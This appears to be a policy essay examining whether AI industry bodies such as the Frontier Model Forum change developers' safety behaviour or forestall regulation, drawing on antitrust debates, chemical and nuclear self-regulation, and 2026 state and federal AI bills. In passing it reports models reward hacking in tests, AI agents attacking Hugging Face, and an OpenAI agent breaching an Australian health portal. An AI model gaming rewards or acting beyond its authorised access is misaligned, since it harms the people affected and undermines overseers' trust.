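OpenAI did not support the request either. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. His view is compatible with Amodei's, because talking about safety carries much less legal risk than agreeing to limit training.

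Two days later Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, said the administration was considering updating its 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any developer with concerns, but none had requested a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. That is a far larger request than a waiver for conversations, and it made Ferguson's suspicion more reasonable.

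As of early December, the government had not announced a waiver or new guidance on AI safety agreements. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay asking Congress for binding rules. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, these rules could include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

### A real obstacle or an excuse?

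Antitrust law is mostly an excuse for not cooperating on warnings and tests. The Forum's members already share warnings. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, and Woodward also considers the existing rules sufficient. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that developers have more room to cooperate than the dispute suggests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

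Most of the antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that companies have a long history of using safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition, given the engineers' case. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, so readers cannot check their interests.

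Competition law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown. Kanter says companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products, which is true of a single product because its developer can hold it back alone. Anthropic, for example, says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But a developer would want a binding promise from its rivals before it stopped for a year, and Felstead shows that this is the kind of agreement courts are most likely to condemn.

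Developers could find out more about what the law allows by drafting a specific agreement and asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. The agreement would name an independent tester, define the danger that triggers a pause and set a condition for ending it. No developer is publicly known to have done this. A refusal would be good evidence that the law is stopping them. A favourable letter would remove one reason for delay, although developers would still risk private lawsuits.

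Congress could remove most of the problem by requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its competitors, as Felstead notes, and a rival could not gain an advantage by refusing to sign. Congress had passed no such law by the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

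## Does membership change what companies do?

Until lawmakers require developers to hold back, industry bodies depend on companies keeping promises that may cost them money. Other industries have relied on such promises, with mixed results.

### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to run an extra safety test before releasing a model. The test costs $30 million. It makes a public disaster less likely, which is worth $20 million to the firm that runs it and another $20 million to its rival, because customers and lawmakers would blame the whole industry for one. The table shows each firm's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

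| | Firm B tests | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | A +10, B +10 | A −10, B +20 |
| **Firm A skips** | A +20, B −10 | A 0, B 0 |

Firm A does better by skipping the test, whatever B does. If B tests, A gains 20 by skipping and only 10 by testing. If B skips, A breaks even by skipping and loses 10 by testing. B faces the same choice, so both firms skip and gain nothing, although each would have gained 10 if both had tested.

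If the firms join an industry body and promise to test, but nobody checks and breaking the promise carries no penalty, the numbers in the table stay the same and each firm still gains $10 million by skipping. Skipping stops being profitable only when the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty exceeds $10 million. If the body catches one offender in four, the penalty must be more than $40 million. If the test brought no benefit to the firm that ran it, the expected penalty would have to exceed the test's full $30 million cost, so at the same odds the penalty would have to be more than $120 million.

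The penalty need not be a fine. A firm might lose customers when the public learns that it broke its word. But a voluntary body cannot impose a penalty larger than the value of membership, because the firm can leave instead. (FINRA avoids this problem because the law requires most brokers to belong.)

Sharing information is sometimes enough to change what a company does. If a warning about a jailbreak lets a company fix its model cheaply, the company gains from acting on it even without the threat of a penalty. Some firms would also run the expensive test without an industry body. Firm A would do so if a disaster would hurt it so badly that its own test was worth $35 million to it. A might then join a body and behave well, without the body having changed what it does.

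*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists two problems besides this temptation to free-ride on others' efforts. The first is adverse selection, where firms with poor records join to improve their image. The second is moral hazard, where members make less effort once the group's good name protects them.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

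A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes emerged in industries the public thought unsafe or untrustworthy. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created such a code, Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership.

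The code contained more than 100 management practices but left each company to set its own targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year and reported it to the association, which had not expelled anyone for falling short.

Some scholars thought the programme could work without penalties. Executives might adopt new values, learn from other members how to save money by polluting less, or be embarrassed to lag behind their peers. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested this idea against the view that members would exploit the lack of penalties.

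King and Lenox used emissions reports that factories had to file by law, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. To compare a small paint factory with a large fertiliser plant, they estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each one was above or below that level.

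Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but this test can detect an effect only among firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

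The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Members improved a lot, but this is not good evidence that Responsible Care worked, because they continued at about their old pace after 1990 while non-members began to improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it.

King and Lenox's study did not measure accidents, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. The industry later replaced the programme's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited the research with directly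 helping the programme achieve its promise.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects and grades its members' plants. The utilities' chief executives learn how their plants compare, so a poor grade embarrasses an executive in front of peers. The industry's insurer has also used the grades in setting premiums, which gives utilities a financial reason to improve.

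The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs INPO with the power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a member. The commission could then inspect the plant itself, and in one of the two cases it ordered a shutdown. In terms of the two-firm example, inspections raise the chance of detection and the regulator makes the penalty very large. Government regulation also limited competition between utilities, so one that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a cheaper rival.

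The scholar Joseph Rees, whom King and Lenox cite, judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His judgement is harder to test than the findings on chemicals because every American nuclear utility joined, which left no non-members to compare, and because the regulator tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

### What AI bodies have in common with them

The Frontier Model Forum shares some of INPO's advantages but lacks its means of enforcement.

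| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | No, 130 to 160 firms | Yes | Yes, six |
| One firm's disaster harms the others | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Limited competition between members | No | Yes | No |
| Inspections | None; members assessed themselves | By INPO's own staff | None |
| Regulator that can punish a failing member | None behind the code | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None behind its guidance |

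With only six members, each company can more easily notice what the others do. Because they share a reputation, each has a reason to care about the others' safety, but this may not lead them to improve it. King and Lenox point out that an association protecting its members' reputation can work on public perception without fixing the underlying problem. A fishing association doesn't have that option, because its members lose their income if the fish disappear.

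The White House Accord and the planned Standards Authority would add outside auditors, but neither has an announced penalty for failing an audit.

AI also has no equivalent of the factory emissions reports. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required both groups to report their emissions of the same chemicals every year. Researchers studying AI developers mostly have to rely on what each company chooses to publish.

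### How companies scored on their White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about 76% of the answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

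The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero, though some may have good security that they prefer not to describe. High scores can also be misleading. The researchers gave full marks for labelling synthetic audio and images to companies that make neither, and gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

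The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself earned them a point, because one question was whether a company belonged to a group that shares information about risks. But that question is worth only about three percentage points, so it explains little of the 33-point gap.

The ten non-members are a poor comparison group because they include Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, which mostly build products on AI and do not compete to develop the most capable models. A promise to guard the weights of a frontier model hardly applies to them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments fit each company's actual business.

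The first companies to sign also scored higher than later ones, at 69% against 45% for those that joined in September 2023. However, six of the seven original signatories are the Forum's members, so this is nearly the same finding. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 37%. Its low score may not be due to staying out of the Forum, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in 2024, which left fewer people to carry out its promises.

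### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compares companies that are closer rivals. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine developers on 37 indicators, including their tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling very advanced systems. Seven outside experts graded the subjects they knew best, using evidence up to 3 June, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4 points and an F close to zero.

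| Company | Forum member | White House commitments, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Google | Yes | 77% | C (2.01), for Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Yes | 67% | D+ (1.32) |
| Microsoft | Yes | 73% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Yes | 67% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | No | Did not sign | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Did not sign | D− (0.87) |
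| xAI | No | Did not sign | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | Did not sign | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No | Did not sign | F (0.33) |

The four Forum members took the top four places again, averaging 2.07 points against 0.64 for the five non-members. None of these non-members appears in the White House study, so members lead in two different comparisons.

Even the members scored no higher than D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute also said it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. The Forum requires applicants to have a review process, but this is a weak safeguard if the executives who want a release can overrule it.

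The index favours companies that disclose more. Answering the institute's survey counts towards the grade, and all four members answered it, as did Z.ai. The institute cannot verify most of what companies report. It also grades companies on whether they endorsed a call it organised in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence for the time being. A company could reasonably reject that call and still test its models well.

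### Careful members or careful applicants?

These gaps could exist because joining the Forum raises a company's score, or because companies that already score well are the ones that join. Suppose every company would score 40 without the Forum, and joining adds 35 points. Members would then score 75 and non-members 40. The scores would be the same if the Forum changed nothing, but careful companies already scored 75, careless ones scored 40, and only the careful ones joined. Comparing scores at one point in time therefore cannot show which explanation is correct.

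The second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the gap, because the Forum's entry conditions select for cautious companies. Its members are also large and rich enough to afford safety teams. In the chemical industry, by contrast, firms that polluted more were more likely to join. King and Lenox could adjust for this because they followed the same firms for years.

Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum in May 2024, offer the closest thing to a before-and-after test. Seven months later, each scored 67% on the White House commitments, while the four founders averaged 78%. The founders had belonged for longer, so the gap would be consistent with membership gradually improving companies' behavior. But the founders may also have been more cautious from the start, and Wang and colleagues did not score any company before May 2024.

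Even with earlier scores, the Forum's effect would be hard to separate from that of the Seoul commitments, because Amazon and Meta signed them in the same week as they joined the Forum. A researcher would have to compare their progress with that of companies such as Cohere and IBM, which signed the commitments but did not join the Forum. If Amazon and Meta improved more, there would be stronger evidence that membership contributed.

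Between the institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta's grade rose, OpenAI's fell, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same. Of the grades for the four non-members the institute had assessed before, three fell and one did not change. This comparison slightly favours the Forum, but it covers only about half a year, and the panel had a new member.

Results from tests of the models themselves are more mixed. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan published results on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's larger Gemini models were the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide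 in a document or web page. Companies with the same membership, or a single company, can therefore release models that behave very differently.

### Members weaken their own promises

In 2026 several Forum members did not keep promises they had when they joined, which suggests that membership does not make companies more careful. The Future of Life Institute found that all four Forum members it graded (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

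The clearest case is Anthropic, which published the first frontier AI framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026. It also turned a future security standard, meant to stop state-backed hackers from stealing its models, into an industry-wide recommendation.

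Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions: its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had moved slowly on safety, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards alone. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

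This is firm A's reasoning in the example. Anthropic had belonged to the Forum for two and a half years, along with most of its leading American competitors, and still didn't expect them to match its safeguards. The Forum had not given its members enough confidence in one another to keep a burdensome promise.

The change was less drastic than it may sound. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it can miss without breaking a commitment, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk of its models, including some it uses only internally.

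Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic probably would not have paused anyway, and they preferred honesty to a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. thezvi was more critical, concluding in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments.

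A new promise from Anthropic could help with the two-firm problem. The company says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is more effective than its own and costs about the same. If firm A reliably matches whatever firm B does, B can no longer skip the test while A pays for one. B must then choose between both firms testing, which earns it $10 million, and neither testing, which earns it nothing. This works only if B trusts A to match it, and Anthropic's wording gives the company several ways to avoid doing so. The Forum could make such promises more credible by confirming which safeguards each member has in place.

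A company's own framework can still change what it does. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters, introduced in May 2025, against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. thezvi, despite his criticism, agrees that Anthropic got them to do this. All three companies were in the Forum by then, but Anthropic credits its own example, not the Forum.

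Companies outside the Forum had made fewer promises that they could later weaken. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI and was due to publish a framework by February 2025, but the institute found none in mid-2026. xAI, also a non-member, did publish one. Members have a better record than most non-members on publishing frameworks, but they have done much less well at keeping the hardest promise in them.

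Anthropic has also revised its framework often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026, more than in the previous two and a half years. Frequent revision may be sensible when models improve quickly, but outsiders have to keep checking which promises still apply. Anthropic also judges whether it has met its own goals. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reported that it had met one goal nearly three months early, which was to build an automated system that could match the people in its public bounty programme at finding jailbreaks.

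### A delay that no body required

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* adds that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved dozens of employees from developing models to security, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision and that the delay might last longer.

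The delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, since competitors can use the time to catch up. Anthropic's shares rose 8%, which suggests investors were not alarmed, though other news may have affected the price. But the delay is not evidence that membership changes what companies do. Amodei presented it as Anthropic's own precaution, no known Forum rule required it, and the company can end it on its own. It also does not oblige OpenAI, Google or any other competitor to wait.

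## Do these bodies delay regulation or prepare it?

Dario Amodei asked Congress for binding rules on the same day he announced Anthropic's pause. Critics of industry bodies expect developers instead to accept modest duties voluntarily so that lawmakers see less need for strict ones. This is called forestalling regulation. It differs from legal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, although a company may want both.

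### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett turned the suspicion into an economic model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). To get a law passed, the public has to spend time and money organising, learning the subject and lobbying. Firms know this, and can improve their conduct just enough that the remaining benefit of a law no longer justifies campaigning for it.

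Suppose a safety law would be worth $100 million to the public and cost the industry $60 million. A campaign for it would cost the public $30 million and is certain to succeed. If firms do nothing, the public will campaign because it gains a net $70 million.

Now suppose firms first adopt voluntary measures worth $V million to the public. The law would then add only $(100 − V) million, so a $30 million campaign for it is worthwhile only if V is below 70. Firms therefore adopt measures worth $70 million. If they choose the cheapest measures first, these might cost them $35 million, compared with $60 million under the law. The public is no worse off, since the law would also have left it with $70 million after the cost of the campaign.

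The public gains more from voluntary measures if the campaign might fail. With an even chance of success, campaigning is worth 50 − 30 = $20 million on average. Voluntary measures stop the campaign once their value, V, reaches $40 million, because the expected gain from campaigning, half of 100 − V, is then no more than the $30 million it costs. The public then has $40 million for certain instead of an average of $20 million.

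| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Public's average gain if firms do nothing | Voluntary measures that stop the campaign | Firms' average cost with a campaign | Firms' cost with voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $70 million | $70 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $40 million | $30 million | $15 million |
| 30% or less | Nothing, so nobody campaigns | None needed | Nothing | Nothing |

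Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which both sides gain in this way, once the cost of influencing policy is included. They found that American factories released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by the membership of conservation groups, grew. As the last row of the table shows, firms that expect no law have no reason to offer anything. A company that lobbies to make laws harder to pass therefore weakens its own reason to behave well voluntarily.

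The public can lose if the measures are worth less than they seem. If people in the first case believe they are getting $70 million of safety but actually get $20 million, campaigning would have left them $50 million better off. They also lose if firms drop the measures once public attention moves on. Both dangers are serious for AI, because outsiders can rarely tell how well a safeguard works, and in 2026 several developers weakened their promises to pause.

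Malhotra, Monin and Tomz later tested whether voluntary programmes reduce demand for laws. For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), they ran experiments on American environmental policy with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This suggests that an industry body can forestall a law more effectively than a single company's promise can. It also gives members a reason unrelated to safety to recruit companies such as xAI.

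Pledges don't seem to have satisfied many Americans. A 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The figure might have been higher without the pledges, so it does not refute the theory.

### Reputation and influence

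Other critics focus more on who defines the problem than on how much companies volunteer. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that companies and governments were treating ethics as an easier alternative to law. He proposed that an ethics body should at least have outside participants, independent oversight and published reasons for its decisions. The Frontier Model Forum has none of these formally. The Partnership on AI has outside participants, but Access Now left because it thought they had too little influence.

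The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was a member of the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 AI ethics guidelines. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he wrote that he had helped draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. Industry members objected, and the published guidelines listed these uses as concerns instead. The guidelines did not prevent the EU from adopting its AI Act in 2024, which bans several uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring.

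For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some issues and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned capturing academic research, and nine mentioned managing what officials learn. These are the experts' impressions and do not measure how much any law changed.

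An industry body can do at least two of these things without lobbying. The Forum sets an agenda when it chooses biological and cyber misuse as its main subjects, and it shapes what officials know when its director testifies to Congress. Officials may learn much that is true and useful from the Forum, but they will hear less about subjects its members have not asked it to study.

### From frameworks to statutes

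The history of frontier AI frameworks is the best evidence for the opposite view, that voluntary practice prepares the ground for law. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, first Anthropic's and then those that companies promised in Seoul. On 29 September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it.

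California's legislature cited the voluntary frameworks as part of its reason for acting. It noted in the law's opening findings that major developers had already adopted them as good practice, but that not all of these companies reported consistently enough to protect the public. The companies had shown that they could do this work, and their inconsistent reporting was an argument for requiring it.

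New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply.

| Duty | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
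|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Promise to publish | Must publish and follow | Must publish and follow | Must give to the EU's AI Office |
| Reporting serious incidents | No deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Consider where appropriate | Describe any use of it | Describe any use of it | Required, with exceptions |
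| Holding back a model whose risk is unacceptable | Promised | Not required | Not required | Required, by the company's own criteria |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California and New York made safety documentation compulsory but left out the hardest promise, which is not to release a model that is too dangerous. New York's legislature originally voted to prohibit the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul's amendments removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's. Under both laws, companies still set their own thresholds.

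Anthropic removed its promise to pause from its framework in 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Under the law, California can punish a company for breaking its framework, but it cannot stop the company from rewriting it. Anthropic only had to publish the new framework and explain the change, which it did.

The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so a duty to report the attack would have depended on whether it fell into the second category. Lawmakers who base rules on voluntary practice may reproduce its gaps.

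Later measures are stricter, especially on audits. Illinois passed a law under which an outside auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Licensed auditors would visit the largest developers every six months with full access to records, staff and systems, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would also judge whether a developer's framework was adequate for catastrophic risks, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* points out. They could therefore object if a company set its thresholds too high.

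The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi called it essentially a federal version of the California and New York laws. He had not read the full bill, but noted that it does not require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any set level. He also warned that enforcement would depend on a single Commerce Department official, who could leave the law unused if they had no interest in the job.

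### Where the Forum's members stood

The Forum takes no position on bills, but its members do. Their first big test was California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm. In the table, a dash means the company took no prominent public position of its own.

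| Member | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU code (2025) | Federal bills (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | – | – | Signed | – |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Signed | Supports compulsory audits |
| Google | Objected | – | Signed | Google DeepMind supports compulsory audits |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after it passed | Refused to sign | – |
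| Microsoft | – | – | Signed | – |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with EU or federal schemes instead | Signed | Supports compulsory audits, without backing the whole bill |

The members took no common position on any of these laws. They came closest on the EU code, but Meta refused to sign it, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Lawmakers therefore can't infer from the Forum's abstention what its members want. The abstention also doesn't restrain the members, so a company can send staff to the Forum to write about safety frameworks while its lobbyists oppose a bill that would require them.

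Companies can also act through other associations. TechNet, a trade group to which several Forum members belong, opposed SB 1047. Hendrix lists two more, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the supporters of the Obernolte and Trahan draft. Companies and their leaders also spend money on elections. Greg Brockman, who signed the White House Accord for OpenAI, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

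OpenAI's position has changed the most. In September 2026 its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company could support the FRONTIER Act's audits. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a specific federal requirement for outside checks on developers' work, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), which relays a Politico report. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* also covered the endorsement. The week before, OpenAI had supported a California bill on accrediting the auditors.

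Legal preemption is a more likely attraction for OpenAI than the cynical explanation that a large company welcomes rules its small rivals cannot afford, since the audits would apply only to developers with very high revenue and spending on computing. The June draft would have blocked state laws on how developers build models for three years, and thezvi says the July bill would do so permanently. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". OpenAI could therefore accept a real duty and still have fewer regulators to satisfy.

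Whether that is a good trade for the public depends on enforcement. A national audit that judged whether a framework was good enough could be much stronger than the three state laws, which at most check whether a company follows a framework it wrote itself. But Transformer notes that states would lose the power to tighten their rules, and Congress has so far passed no frontier safety law to replace them. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

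### Did officials use pledges as a reason to wait?

If pledges forestall laws, officials should sometimes say that a pledge makes a law unnecessary. Clear examples are hard to find.

The closest example comes from the White House in September 2026. Trump asked developers for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will monitor them, the Associated Press reported. The White House had also reportedly left it to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to act first on standards. Officials did put an industry effort ahead of public rules in this case. But Trump already favoured a hands-off approach, and Meta, Nvidia and xAI had lobbied against the federal alternative. He might well have done the same even if there had been no accord to sign.

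Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is a weaker case. He mentioned in his veto message that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing guidance, but his main objection was that the bill singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them. He signed SB 53 a year later.

Britain has relied on voluntary cooperation the longest. Its AI Security Institute tests models that developers choose to provide, and has no legal right to see them. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee in the House of Commons, asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that they were not. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed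 that each company used different thresholds and judged for itself whether it met them (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of any duty to report near misses, and asks for a regulator that could halt risky training.

The committee cannot make law, and the government has not adopted its plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has instead asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that he wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027. A year is a long wait for a country that already has the expertise to test models. However,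 Burnham did not claim that companies' promises made a law unnecessary.

Some officials, by contrast, see a voluntary pledge as a step toward law. When Amodei and Altman promised to let outside evaluators into their companies, a member of Trahan's staff called it an important signal for turning the idea into law, Diario Libre reported. Opponents of regulation also see voluntary measures as a step toward law, and dislike them for that reason. In a post quoted by Transformer, the policy writer Dean Ball complained that Trump's voluntary testing scheme was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime".

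### Australia's plan for a law

Australia began with guidance, publishing a Voluntary AI Safety Standard in 2024 while it considered ten mandatory guardrails for AI. In August 2025 its Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended against mandatory rules to avoid discouraging innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The government shelved the guardrails that December, Johnson (2025) reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*. Its main stated reason was existing law, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, a part of the national plan, described as strong and largely technology-neutral.

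In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached the Australian government's health-statistics portal and reached private files. OpenAI had signed the White House and Seoul pledges, belonged to the Forum and had agreed to share warnings with its competitors. Yet it told the government only in September, through a general email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct consequences were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

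On 10 November the government proposed compulsory safety duties for every frontier developer that operates in Australia. In iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, ministers promise a new regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. Developers would have to do six things, as Piper Alderman lists them:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
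- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond when standards change

Most of these duties have a voluntary precedent in the Seoul commitments or the Forum's reports, which gave Australia much of its list. The failure of disclosure was a strong reason to make the list compulsory, but not the only one. Albanese had announced a mandatory national standard on 15 July, a day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems and two months before his government learned of the breach. The breach probably explains the emphasis on rapid reporting more than the decision to legislate.

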